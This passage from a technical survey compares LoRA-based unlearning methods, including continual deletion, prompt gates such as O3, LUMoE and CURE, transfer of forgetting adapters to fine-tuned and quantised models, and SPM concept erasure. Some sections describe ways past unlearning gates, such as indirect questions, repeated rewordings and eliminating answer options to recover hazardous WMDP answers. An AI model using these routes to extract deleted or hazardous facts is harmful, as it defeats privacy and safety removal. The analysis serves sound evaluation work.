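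| Late (18–23) | 0.655 | 0.920 | 0.517 | 0.006 |

Changing an early layer affects every layer after it, which probably explains the damage to retained answers. Changing only late layers spares those answers but leaves too little of the network for suppressing the forgotten ones. The middle layers do best on every measure except matching the reference's forget-set overlap, where they overshoot. These results come from one small model and one small task, so the exact range should be tested before it is used in other models.

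Everything before the first adapted layer computes exactly what it did in the original model. If the adapter starts at layer 10, the activations in the first nine layers are unchanged for any given prompt, so they still contain whatever information they had about the forgotten material. Starting earlier would change more of the network, but in this experiment it reduced the model's overlap with the correct answers on the retain set by about a quarter.

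## Handling many deletion requests

An adapter covers only the forget set it was trained on, and deletion requests keep arriving. The publisher can retrain a single adapter on everything requested so far, or train one adapter per request and add them together. It can also keep the adapters separate and use a gate, which is a rule or small network that decides for each prompt whether to apply one. None of the methods below has merged dozens of requests into one set of weights and made the model forget them all without badly damaging it. Gates do better, but they only work for someone who controls how the model runs.

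Retraining a single adapter gives owners one file to attach, but the publisher has to keep every earlier forget set, which is the data it was asked to delete, in order to train on it again. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the forget set is gone once the publisher has handled the request, so training can only continue from the previous state on the new request alone. They had found in an earlier version of the work, *Practical Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), that damage to the model's other abilities then accumulates. They made Llama-2-7B forget questions from four school subjects in turn. By the fourth request, even the two least damaging of the existing methods they tried, which retrain all the weights, had cut accuracy by 20% on a test of everyday reasoning and by 30% on a test of elementary science.

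### Adding adapters together

With one adapter per request, the publisher never has to revisit old data. After n requests the model computes

$$y = Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x + \dots + B_nA_nx$$

The sum can be merged into the weights as usual or stored as a single larger LoRA. Combining thirty of the 17 MB rank-16 adapters described earlier would produce a rank-480 LoRA of about 510 MB.

The trouble is that each adapter learned to work with W alone. Each also disturbs unrelated prompts a little, and the disturbances add up. If every adapter shifts some retained output by 0.1, thirty of them shift it by about 0.55 when the shifts point in random directions, and by 3 when they all point the same way. Adapters made by the same recipe from similar data probably do share directions. (An owner's own task adapter adds another term to the sum.)

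In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that sorts pictures into 100 classes. They trained a rank-4 adapter on each class to be forgotten and subtracted the adapters from the last layer. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on the classes the model should keep and the second is accuracy on those it should forget. The model's accuracy before unlearning was 60.4%.

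| Requests | Plain addition | Plain addition, half strength | Orthogonal projection | Learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 / 0.0 | 56.2 / 5.6 | 58.0 / 33.8 | 59.8 / 51.2 |
| 10 | 37.6 / 1.2 | 51.9 / 13.8 | 57.2 / 48.4 | 59.6 / 57.0 |
| 20 | 25.2 / 0.3 | 45.3 / 10.4 | 58.2 / 48.0 | 60.5 / 55.0 |
| 30 | 12.7 / 0.8 | 35.2 / 10.6 | 58.1 / 53.8 | 59.5 / 59.1 |

Simply adding the adapters at full strength makes the model forget the deleted classes almost perfectly, but after thirty requests it has also lost most of its ability on the 70 classes it should have kept. Each adapter probably learned some features that many classes share, so adding thirty adapters subtracts those features thirty times.

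### Keeping the updates apart

The "orthogonal projection" column is Rahulamathavan and colleagues' own method, which aims to let the publisher merge every update without needing a router. The method stops each new adapter from responding to input directions that earlier ones already use. It keeps a running matrix P, which starts as the identity, and updates it after request k:

$$P_k = P_{k-1} - V_kV_k^{\top}$$

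The method uses singular value decomposition to find the r main input directions of the k-th update, which form the columns of V_k. The next adapter then computes BAPx instead of BAx. If the first adapter uses the direction (1, 0, 0), P turns an input of (3, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1), which the second adapter then processes.

The publisher could train the adapter without P and apply P afterwards, but that can move the trained matrix away from the values that made it work. Applying P during training keeps every gradient step on A in the free directions, so training optimizes the adapter within those directions.

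This keeps the adapters from interfering with each other, but it doesn't directly protect retained data. In the example, an input of (3, 2, 1) still activates both adapters, even if it is unrelated to either request. UUE-L, by contrast, computes its projection from retained text.

After thirty requests, retained accuracy holds up well at 58.1%, but accuracy on the forgotten classes is 53.8%. The model has therefore forgotten very little, despite the abstract's claim of "strong unlearning efficacy". With five requests, halving the strength of plain addition gives a better result. Retained accuracy is about two points lower, but accuracy on the forgotten classes falls to 5.6% instead of 33.8%.

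Part of the reason is that the layer runs out of unused directions. It has 64 inputs, enough for 16 adapters of rank 4 with no shared directions, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that forgetting levels off at about the sixteenth request. By the same count, a matrix with 4,096 inputs has room for 256 adapters of rank 16. It might run out of useful directions much sooner, because a model's activations use some directions far more than others, and a late request could be left with directions that its forget set barely uses. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* applies a related idea to language models by storing gradients from earlier requests and removing their directions from each new update.

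O3, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses a softer constraint. It has a single rank-8 adapter for all requests and trains it on random labels or refusals. From the second request on, the loss includes a penalty for overlap with the previous version of the adapter:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\lVert B_{t-1}^{\top}B_t \rVert^2$$

The penalty uses λ = 0.1 and compares the columns of B, which are the adapter's output directions. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, introduced the idea to teach a model new tasks one after another. That paper calls the matrix A.

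O3's penalty has to stay soft because, if it reached zero, all eight directions would be new and nothing of the previous update would remain in the adapter. The penalty also accounts for only the immediately preceding request.

How much the penalty helps depends on the data. Gao and colleagues made a model forget three domains of CLINC150, a dataset that tests whether the model can recognise what a user wants. Retained accuracy was 21.8% without the penalty and 97.0% with it. Doubling λ raised retained accuracy to 98.5%, but accuracy on the forgotten training examples also rose, from 35.0% to 51.2%. On the school-subject questions, the penalty made little difference to retained accuracy, which was 90.1% without it and 91.1% with it.

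### Switching the adapter on by prompt

Those O3 results also depend on a gate, which compares each prompt with the forget set. The gate for each request is a detector built on RoBERTa-large, a small language model separate from the one being unlearned. It sees only the prompt, and it works in four steps:

1. The detector reads the prompt. At each of its layers, it measures how far the prompt's representation lies from the average for the forget set and how similar it is to the nearest single example.
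2. A classifier fitted only to the forget set turns these scores into one distance from the boundary around typical examples.
3. A formula turns the distance into a weight w, which is highest when the distance is typical of the forget set.
4. If there have been several requests, O3 takes the largest weight and computes y = Wx + wBAx.

Handling these requests doesn't require a retain set, which helps a publisher who no longer has the training data. After three TOFU requests (2, 10 and 20 invented authors), accuracy on the forgotten questions used in training fell from 85.3% to 15.5%, and accuracy on retained authors fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. Forgetting was weaker on CLINC150, where accuracy on the third request's training examples fell only from 99.9% to 40.6%.

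The detector was least accurate at telling retained TOFU authors from forgotten ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly 92.5% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the request, compared with over 99% on the school subjects.

An all-or-nothing gate did much worse than the graded one. On the school subjects, it left accuracy at 42.2% on new questions from the forgotten subjects, while the graded gate left it at 14.0%. The published formula for the weight may explain this:

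$$w = \sigma\big(10\,[1 - \max(p, p') + \min(p, p')]\big)$$

Here p is the estimated share of forget-set examples with a smaller distance than the prompt's, p′ is the same share for the prompt's mirror image about the median, and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket is never negative and w is never below 0.5. If the code follows the formula, a completely unrelated prompt still gets the adapter at half strength. The elementary-science scores are consistent with this, with 80.9% for the graded gate and 83.0% for the all-or-nothing gate.

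Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at 5.6%. The detector files total 1,450 MB, about 37 times the size of the 39 MB adapter they control. Each prompt also passes through one detector per deletion request. Gao and colleagues altered individual characters in the prompts to test whether someone could evade the detectors, and detection barely changed. A question that describes a person without naming them would be a harder test.

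*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUMoE, a method for models that take both images and text. LUMoE selects adapters by entity name instead of similarity. The benchmark covers 127 real entities, such as films, buildings and people, in a sequence of unlearning tasks. For each task, LUMoE trains a separate rank-32 adapter that makes the model refuse questions about that task's entities. When a question arrives, a commercial model, GLM-4V-Plus, acts as the router and identifies the entity from the image and text. LUMoE looks up the name in its lists and merges the matching adapter into the model for that question. If there is no match, or the router's identification is uncertain, the original model answers.

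GPT-4o graded the refusals on what works out to a 0-to-1 scale. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, LUMoE scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the four tasks. These scores stayed the same as later tasks arrived because each adapter is independent of the others. With gradient ascent, the first task's score fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the time the model had unlearned the fourth.

Li and colleagues also removed the gate and trained for refusal on one task after another. The refusal score for the first task rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the score for correct answers on its retained questions fell from 0.51 to 0.27 because the model was learning to refuse everything.

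LUMoE's gate is slow, taking about 2 seconds to name the entity and about 4 to merge the adapter. Its scores also depend heavily on which model is used as the router. With GPT-4o as the router, the refusal score on the third task fell from 0.99 to 0.81. With a small open model, the score for retained questions on the second task fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

Rewording the questions made little difference, and the refusal score stayed above 0.95 for most versions. But the rewording was mild. "Who directed this film?" became "Who was responsible for directing this movie?", and the router could still identify the film the same way.

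### Checking the answer instead of the question

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how an indirect question can get past a gate that sees only the prompt. TOFU includes an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. The direct question about the father's profession names Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but the indirect one asks what career "the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues, which avoids the name a gate might look for.

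Their alternative, CURE, has the original model write a draft answer. A word-matching search then uses the question and the draft to find the most relevant entries in a list of forbidden facts. CURE then attaches its adapter, a rank-32 LoRA called the corrector, which reads the question, the draft and the retrieved facts. If the corrector detects that the draft reveals any of these facts, it writes a new answer. Otherwise, CURE returns the draft unchanged.

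Kim and colleagues trained the corrector once, first to detect and rewrite leaks and then to prefer the safe answer more strongly over the leaked one. A new deletion request only requires adding an entry to the list, without further training.

They compared CURE with ECO, which uses a classifier to spot sensitive prompts and corrupts them before the model reads them, and with RMU, which changes the model's weights. GPT-4o judged how often answers from Llama-3.1-8B leaked the forgotten facts:

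| Model | Leaks, direct questions (%) | Leaks, indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 15.6 |
| Retrained reference | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| ECO | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| CURE | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The original model leaks on only 15.6% of indirect questions, probably because many of them could be about several people. ECO prevents about a ninth of those leaks and CURE about two thirds. RMU does no better than ECO, so the weakness isn't limited to gates. O3 was not in the comparison, but its gate also uses only the prompt and could have the same problem.

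CURE's results on hazardous knowledge are less informative, although they look even stronger. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 62.5% to 0.1%, with almost no change on MMLU. But Kim and colleagues had put these questions and their answers on the forbidden list, so the test doesn't show what happens with hazardous facts that aren't on the list. A score of 0.1% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing. This means the model is avoiding the right answer, so someone could find it by eliminating each option the model chooses and asking again.

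Inference on TOFU took 1.32 times as long with CURE as with the original model. The slowdown depends on how often the corrector has to rewrite, and inference could take nearly twice as long if it rewrote every answer. A chatbot using CURE also couldn't show its answer word by word as it is written, because CURE has to check the complete draft first.

### What a gate gives up

When a gate switches the adapter fully off, the original model answers, so the system keeps its unrelated abilities. LUMoE's general benchmark scores, for example, fell by less than 0.6%.

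But a gated adapter can't be merged, because merging fixes the adapter's strength, and a gate has to vary it from prompt to prompt. (LUMoE does merge, but only for the current question.) The publisher therefore has to ship a detector, a router or a search system with the adapter, and every owner of a descendant has to run it. An owner who merges the adapter anyway applies it at full strength to every prompt, which could cause the sort of damage that Li and colleagues saw without their gate.

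When the gate misses a prompt, the unmodified base model answers it and can reveal the material that was meant to be deleted. If a gate catches 97% of the prompts it should and its misses are independent, someone who tries 20 different wordings has a 46% chance of getting at least one through. LUMoE increases this risk by sending uncertain cases to the original model. This avoids needless refusals for ordinary users, but a publisher with a duty to delete might prefer to send uncertain cases to the adapter.

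The gate also needs a record of what to hide. O3 stores representations of the forgotten examples, LUMoE keeps a list of names, and CURE keeps the questions and answers in plain text. A company that hosts the model can keep these records on its own servers, but a publisher of open weights would have to distribute them with the gate. In CURE's case, that means distributing the facts that people asked the publisher to delete.

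### How far the tests go

The longest sequence in any of these tests is thirty requests, and that was on the small image classifier.

| Method | Most successive requests | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 30 | ResNet-20, last layer only |
| O3 | 10 | Llama-2-7B |
| LUMoE | 5 | LLaVA, 7 and 13 billion parameters |
| CURE | 20 | Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B |

LUMoE's five-task run used only the smaller LLaVA model.

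Gao and colleagues report that O3's lead over other methods grows with the number of requests. When they split ten TOFU authors into five requests, O3's accuracy on held-out questions about the forgotten authors rose from 14.5% at the first request to 19.2% at the fifth, while the strongest competing method's rose from 25.0% to 56.6%. They argue that exact removal is often unnecessary and impractical, and they recommend O3 to companies that host closed models and to users of open models who need to unlearn often. They think publishers of open models, who rarely update them, will often find it more practical to train a new version without the data.

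Li and colleagues call LUMoE an effective baseline, not a final solution. CURE has the best case for scaling, since adding a request takes almost no work and its performance stayed stable over all 20 requests. But its main TOFU test used only 400 question-answer pairs. With a list of millions, the search would have to find the right few entries among many similar ones, and a draft that paraphrases a forbidden fact might not match any of them.

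## Publishing the adapter and attaching it to fine-tuned models

Someone who downloads a forgetting adapter for their fine-tuned model needs it to attach to the model and then make the model forget. Software can check that the adapter attaches, but forgetting needs a separate test, and few such tests have been published. The clearest one comes from image generation, and its main evidence is a set of sample pictures. No published study appears to have attached a LoRA forgetting adapter to someone else's fine-tuned language model.

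### What has to match

A LoRA file stores a pair of factors, A and B, for each adapted matrix and labels the pair with that matrix's name. Loading software looks up the name in the descendant model and attaches the pair there. The descendant must have the same architecture, layer names and matrix shapes as the model the adapter was trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning preserves all three, but pruned and distilled models often don't match because they have lost layers or columns.

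Converting between software libraries can also break the match. Some libraries store an attention layer's query, key and value matrices separately, and others store them as a single block under another name. The owner will probably notice if no names match, but may not if only some match and the software skips the rest, because the model still writes fluent text with part of its adapter missing.

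The version of the base model matters too, and matching shapes don't guarantee a matching version. Meta's original LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same number of layers and the same matrix shapes, so an adapter made for one can load on the other without an error. But Meta trained the two models separately, and a direction that encodes something in one has no particular meaning in the other. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, compared two image models of identical shape trained on different data. The models organised their inputs in similar ways, but their activations had almost no similarity when compared number by number.

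A model fine-tuned from the right base starts with the right directions, but fine-tuning shifts them, changing the input that A receives from earlier layers. Suppose A responds to the direction (1, 0), and a prompt about a forgotten person produces that input in the base. If fine-tuning has changed the input to (0.6, 0.8), the response drops from 1 to 0.6, and the adapter pushes the output only 60% as far. Later layers may also have changed how they use that push. If the owner fine-tuned on the forgotten book, the new weights contain a fresh copy of the material, which the adapter was never trained to suppress.

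The adapter can also unexpectedly damage skills that a model gained through fine-tuning. The publisher's retain set can't cover every subject that owners later teach their models, so the adapter may change a medical or legal model's outputs on inputs where it should have no effect. An owner therefore has to test the fine-tuned model's own skills as well as whether the unlearning worked.

### SPM, a rank-one adapter for image models

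Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, set out to train an eraser once and attach it to many models. They worked with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator with thousands of community fine-tunes. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, guided by a text prompt. Their adapter, called SPM (for "semi-permeable membrane"), erases one concept, such as Snoopy or the style of Van Gogh. At each adapted layer it computes

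$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

This is a rank-1 LoRA, with v_reg as A and v_sig as B. An SPM adds about 0.05% to the model's parameter count. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 gave no clear improvement.

The erasing loss uses the original model's own predictions as a guide. Let ε(c) be the noise that the original model predicts for prompt c, and ε_M(c) the prediction with the adapter attached. For a target concept t and a surrogate s, which is normally an empty prompt, the loss is

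$$L_{\text{era}} = \lVert \varepsilon_M(t) - [\varepsilon(s) - \eta(\varepsilon(t) - \varepsilon(s))] \rVert^2$$

If the original model predicts 0.5 at some point in the image for "Snoopy" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, then with η = 1 the adapted model should predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Training pushes the prediction past the empty-prompt value, away from the value for "Snoopy".

An anchoring loss protects everything else. It samples other concepts c and penalises any change in their predictions:

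$$L_{\text{anc}} = \lVert \varepsilon_M(c) - \varepsilon(c) \rVert^2$$

The chance of sampling a concept is proportional to 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between its text encoding and the target's. A concept with a similarity of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be sampled as one with a similarity of 0.9, so near-synonyms can change along with the target. The total loss is L_era + λL_anc, with λ usually set to 1,000. Neither term needs training images, because the original model supplies all the predictions.

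SPM is a gated adapter, meaning its strength also varies with the prompt when the model runs. The strength γ is either the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For a prompt describing a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is 0.46, but every token of the name is present, so γ is 1. An owner attaches several SPMs by adding them together, each at its own strength.

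Lyu and colleagues first tested SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model they had trained it on. They used CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a text, to check whether each image generated from a Snoopy prompt was closer to "Snoopy" or to the surrogate. The first column below gives the percentage closer to the surrogate. The other columns give the Fréchet inception distance between images of other subjects and the original model's images of them, where lower means less change. All three comparison methods retrain the model's own weights.

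| Method | Snoopy erased (%) | Drift, Mickey | Drift, Pikachu | Drift, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| ESD | 77.6 | 129.1 | 72.2 | 45.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 5.5 | 110.9 | 71.2 | 96.4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.3 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| SPM | 20.1 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 10.1 |

SPM preserves other subjects far better than the other methods do, but its erasure is much weaker than ESD's. Measured by CLIP similarity, four out of five images were still closer to Snoopy than to the empty prompt. Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia used "dog" as the surrogate, so their erasure figures aren't strictly comparable. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient, based on sample images in which Snoopy no longer appears. A publisher who wants stronger erasure can raise η. At η = 10, the erasure figure doubled to 41.4%, while drift on Mickey rose only to 29.8.

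Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, found the same pattern when they ran SPM themselves. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, the CLIP score for images of it fell from 0.256 to 0.190 with SPM and to 0.111 with ESD. For Tokyo Tower, which should have been preserved, the score fell from 0.283 to 0.277 with SPM and to 0.177 with ESD. When the target was "banana", they found it hard to interpret SPM's images as a successful erasure. They also doubt that CLIP scores measure erasure well, since a model can get a low score by drawing something unrelated to the prompt.

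### Attaching SPM to other models

To test transfer, Lyu and colleagues took SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and three popular community models: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both continue from version 1.2. In the sample images, the target concepts are gone and other subjects are largely intact.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is a small number of chosen pictures. The appendix adds more pictures but gives no erasure rate for any transferred adapter, so readers can't tell how often Snoopy disappeared from Realistic Vision's images. Lyu and colleagues could have measured this, since they scored 800 images per concept on the original model.

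The appendix describes how some transfers went wrong. An SPM for "cat" made cats vanish from the community models' images or turn into people, who often kept the cat ears. An SPM for nudity failed to clothe the figures in community models' images until Lyu and colleagues doubled its strength to 2. They also list a strength of 2 for the nudity test on the original model, so it isn't clear that the community models needed a higher strength than the original. But an owner who attached the file at the default strength of 1 would still have got nude figures, even though the file loaded correctly.

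Merging an SPM or any other gated adapter would make its strength constant. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Mickey as the target, switching off the prompt-dependent strength raised drift on Snoopy from 31.3 to 50.3. Unexpectedly, it also raised erasure of Mickey from 13.5% to 35.1%. The formula already gives full strength to any prompt containing "Mickey", so erasure should have stayed about the same.

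Fuchi and Takagi suggest editing Stable Diffusion's separate text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, because people who train community models often leave it unchanged. The edited encoder could then replace the original in all of those models, and its output would be identical in each. Fuchi and Takagi present this as a likely advantage but don't measure it on community models. Language models have no separate encoder of this kind.

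### When training once is cheaper

Lyu and colleagues list the cost of each method in GPU-hours. An SPM takes 1.2 hours per concept, however many models it goes on. Concept Ablation takes 0.15 hours to prepare data and 0.25 to train, for every concept and every model. For one concept on n models, the costs are therefore

$$1.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4n$$

which are equal at three models. With five models, SPM costs 1.2 hours per concept and Concept Ablation costs 2. ESD takes 0.7 hours per concept per model, so SPM is cheaper than ESD from the second model on.

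Each attached SPM adds 0.15 seconds to the 3 seconds it otherwise takes to generate an image, so attaching 20 doubles the generation time. For 20 concepts and five models, SPM takes 16 fewer GPU-hours to prepare than Concept Ablation, but the 3 extra seconds per image cancel that saving after 19,200 images across all five models. A busy service might produce that many in a day.

Faster erasure methods further weaken the argument that a portable adapter saves retraining. Fuchi and Takagi's method takes 7 to 8 seconds per concept and needs four pictures of the thing to be erased, so retraining every fine-tuned model separately would take very little time. An adapter would still be useful to owners who can't run training or who shouldn't be given the forget set.

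A host that holds every model fine-tuned from a base model can update them directly, without a portable adapter file. *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024) describes a method that follows the family tree of models, calculates which parameters in each model matter to the data being forgotten, and updates them all.

### The nearest evidence from language models

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, came closest to testing the idea on language models. Their method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps that make the forget set less likely. Before each step, it estimates how sensitive the model's outputs on retained text are to each possible change in the weights, then shrinks the step in the sensitive directions:

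$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}g$$

Here g is the gradient of the forgetting objective, and the matrix G holds the sensitivities. On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

To transfer the forgetting, McKinney and colleagues subtract the base weights from the unlearned weights and add the difference to a fine-tuned model:

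$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An owner who merges a forgetting adapter into a fine-tuned model adds a saved update to the model's weights. The fine-tunes tested were short runs of 200 steps, with 8 text sequences per step, on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or part of the forget set. Adding the saved update lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions in all three cases, even after training on the forget set. K-FADE's update transferred better than those of two other methods, RMU and ELM. That may be because it avoids directions that other text relies on, which ordinary fine-tuning is likely to change most.

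So a forgetting update can survive some further training of the base, but this test differs from the publisher's situation in several ways. The update changed two full matrices in each of four layers instead of using low-rank ones, so its roughly 470 million numbers would make a file of about 940 MB. McKinney and colleagues made the fine-tunes themselves, and 1,600 sequences is very little compared with what goes into a serious community model. They report the results only as a bar chart of accuracy on the hazardous questions, so the effect on what the fine-tuned model had learned is unknown. They recommend the method to companies that control the weights, such as those offering fine-tuning as a service.

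Adapters that add a skill have passed a more thorough test. In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained rank-8 LoRAs on Mistral-7B for seven tasks. They then trained the base model further on a large set of instructions and attached the unchanged LoRAs to the new version. The table compares the transferred LoRAs with LoRAs trained for the new version.

| Task | New version alone | With the old adapter | With a new adapter |
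|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.2 | 41.3 | 35.0 |

The old adapters did almost as well as new ones, and better on the mathematics problems. Khan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but it is less convincing than these accuracy figures. They show that the difference between the old adapter and a new one is 79 to 194 times smaller than the model's full weights, depending on the task. But any adapter is tiny compared with the full weights, so by the same reasoning the adapter itself would be negligible, and it clearly isn't.

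Forgetting is probably harder to carry over than a skill. A sentiment adapter can fail on 4% of sentences and still be excellent, but a forgetting adapter that lets the model answer 4% of questions about someone's address has leaked the address. Also, the further training in Khan and colleagues' experiment helped with most of the tasks or had no effect on them, whereas an owner's training data may work against a forgetting adapter by mentioning the forgotten person or quoting the forgotten book.

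### Moving to a different base

When the publisher releases a new base or a slimmed-down one, an adapter trained on the old base needs translating. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to directions that the base's own weights already use, so the adapter can be moved to a related image model without training. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) drops that restriction and maps both the used and the unused directions of the old weights onto the new ones. Son and colleagues run the same small set of examples through both models, find the rotations that best align their activations and gradients, and apply them to the update. All three methods aim to transfer skills or styles, but Park and Cho (2026) test removal in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, using models that match images with text. They record how fine-tuning on a task shifts one model's image–text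 similarities, reverse the sign, and solve for a change to another model's last layer that produces the reversed shift. This lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 points on a control task. The result is promising for classifiers, but it doesn't show that the method could make a language model forget a book.

### Quantised descendants

Many people run models in quantised form, with each weight rounded to one of a few levels to save memory. At 4 bits there are only 16 levels. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, give the gap between levels for a block of weights as

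$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the gap is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises one weight from 0.032 to 0.033. At 4 bits both values round to 0.03, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to different levels, and the change survives. A larger change, from 0.032 to 0.036, survives at 4 bits as well, because 0.036 rounds to 0.04.

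Even a small change can push a weight across a rounding boundary if the weight is already close to one. If every weight in the block rises by 0.001, about one in ten will cross a boundary and jump by 0.01, while the rest will round to the same values as before. Rounding therefore turns a small, uniform update into larger jumps in some of the weights, and whether the forgetting survives has to be measured.

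An owner can avoid the problem by leaving the adapter unmerged. The model then computes Q(W)x + BAx, where Q(W) is the rounded matrix and BA keeps its full precision. *MAAT* works this way, with a LoRA trained on top of a 4-bit base. Rounding the base still slightly changes the activations that reach A, but not the update itself. The risk arises when an owner merges the adapter and then quantises the result, which is the usual way to produce a single small file.

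Abitante and colleagues tested that route on Llama-2-7B with the MUSE benchmark. They expected LoRA to help because it can be trained at learning rates of around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁵ or less for training all the weights, and so produces larger changes that are more likely to cross a rounding boundary. The table shows scores on the Harry Potter books before and after rounding to 4 bits. "Ascent" is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text, and "NPO" is negative preference optimisation with ordinary training on retained text.

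| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| Ascent, all weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| Ascent, merged LoRA | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO, merged LoRA | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |

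Rounding the weights after merging the LoRAs barely changed verbatim recall. With NPO, it reduced retained knowledge by 1.6 points, compared with 9.9 points when all the weights had been trained.

However, the experiment doesn't show that LoRA prevents the failure that motivated it. Earlier researchers had reported that 4-bit rounding returns models to their state before unlearning, and Abitante and colleagues describe it the same way. But in their own results, the models unlearned with all weights mostly scored lower after rounding, both on the forgotten books and on everything else. Little forgotten knowledge returned for LoRA to suppress, and its main advantage was in preserving the abilities the models were meant to keep. They also searched over ranks, scales and learning rates to find LoRA settings that withstand rounding, which may have favoured LoRA.

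On the BBC news articles, the adapters forgot little to begin with. The LoRA trained with gradient ascent and the penalty left verbatim recall at 52.3, compared with 56.9 before unlearning. With NPO, the 4-bit LoRA model recalled more of the forgotten text than the model with all weights trained, at 37.8 compared with 23.9. In every run, the adapter was attached to the model it was trained on. Nobody has yet reported what happens when an owner merges one into a fine-tuned descendant and then quantises it. Research on the subject is still thin. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026) describes SURE, a 2024 method, as the only one to address unlearning and quantisation together in language models, although Abitante and colleagues had also done so in February.

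### What to publish with the file

Since attachment proves so little, the publisher should supply enough information for owners to install the adapter correctly and check that it works.

A checksum of the base model's weights identifies its exact version. An owner who keeps their task adapter separate from the base can verify the checksum directly. A fully fine-tuned model won't match, so its owner has to check the copy they started from. If that copy is gone, they can subtract the published base from their own weights. The difference is usually much smaller than the weights themselves if the model was fine-tuned from that base, but about 1.4 times as large as the weights if the two models were trained independently and have weights of similar scale.

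The file should list every adapted matrix by name and shape, so that software can reject a partial match. It also needs the scale, α/r. An adapter trained at rank 16 with α = 32 has a scale of 2, and software that uses a scale of 1 will apply only half the intended update. Including a few harmless prompts, along with the probabilities that the base model should produce with the adapter attached, would let an owner check the installation on the base model before attaching the adapter to the fine-tuned descendant.

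The publisher should report test results on named descendants, including at least one lightly tuned model, one that has had much more training, and a 4-bit copy made after merging. The report should give each model's forgetting and retention scores with and without the adapter, because fine-tuning alone can lower a model's score on the forget set. It should also name any descendants on which the adapter failed. Owners of unlisted models will need a test they can run themselves, but sharing one is a problem when the questions contain the private facts.

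A version number and a permanent page showing which version is current would let the publisher withdraw or replace an adapter, and let owners find out that theirs is faulty or out of date. The page should say whether a new version replaces the old one or adds to it, because attaching both sums their updates. Replacing an unmerged adapter means swapping one file. An owner who has merged it must first subtract the old BA, so they need the old file or a way to download it again. If they have also quantised the model, subtraction no longer recovers the original weights, and they have to go back to an earlier copy.

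## Running the adapter beside a model's own task adapters

Many model owners keep their task adapter as a separate file, so a forgetting adapter becomes the second adapter on the same base. Within a layer, the two updates add together. But the task adapter can restore what the forgetting adapter removes, and common ways of combining adapters can weaken or cancel the forgetting. There is almost no direct evidence for language models, and no published experiment appears to have run a forgetting adapter beside an independently trained task adapter and measured both. The available evidence comes from work on merging ordinary adapters, on one safety adapter, and on image models.

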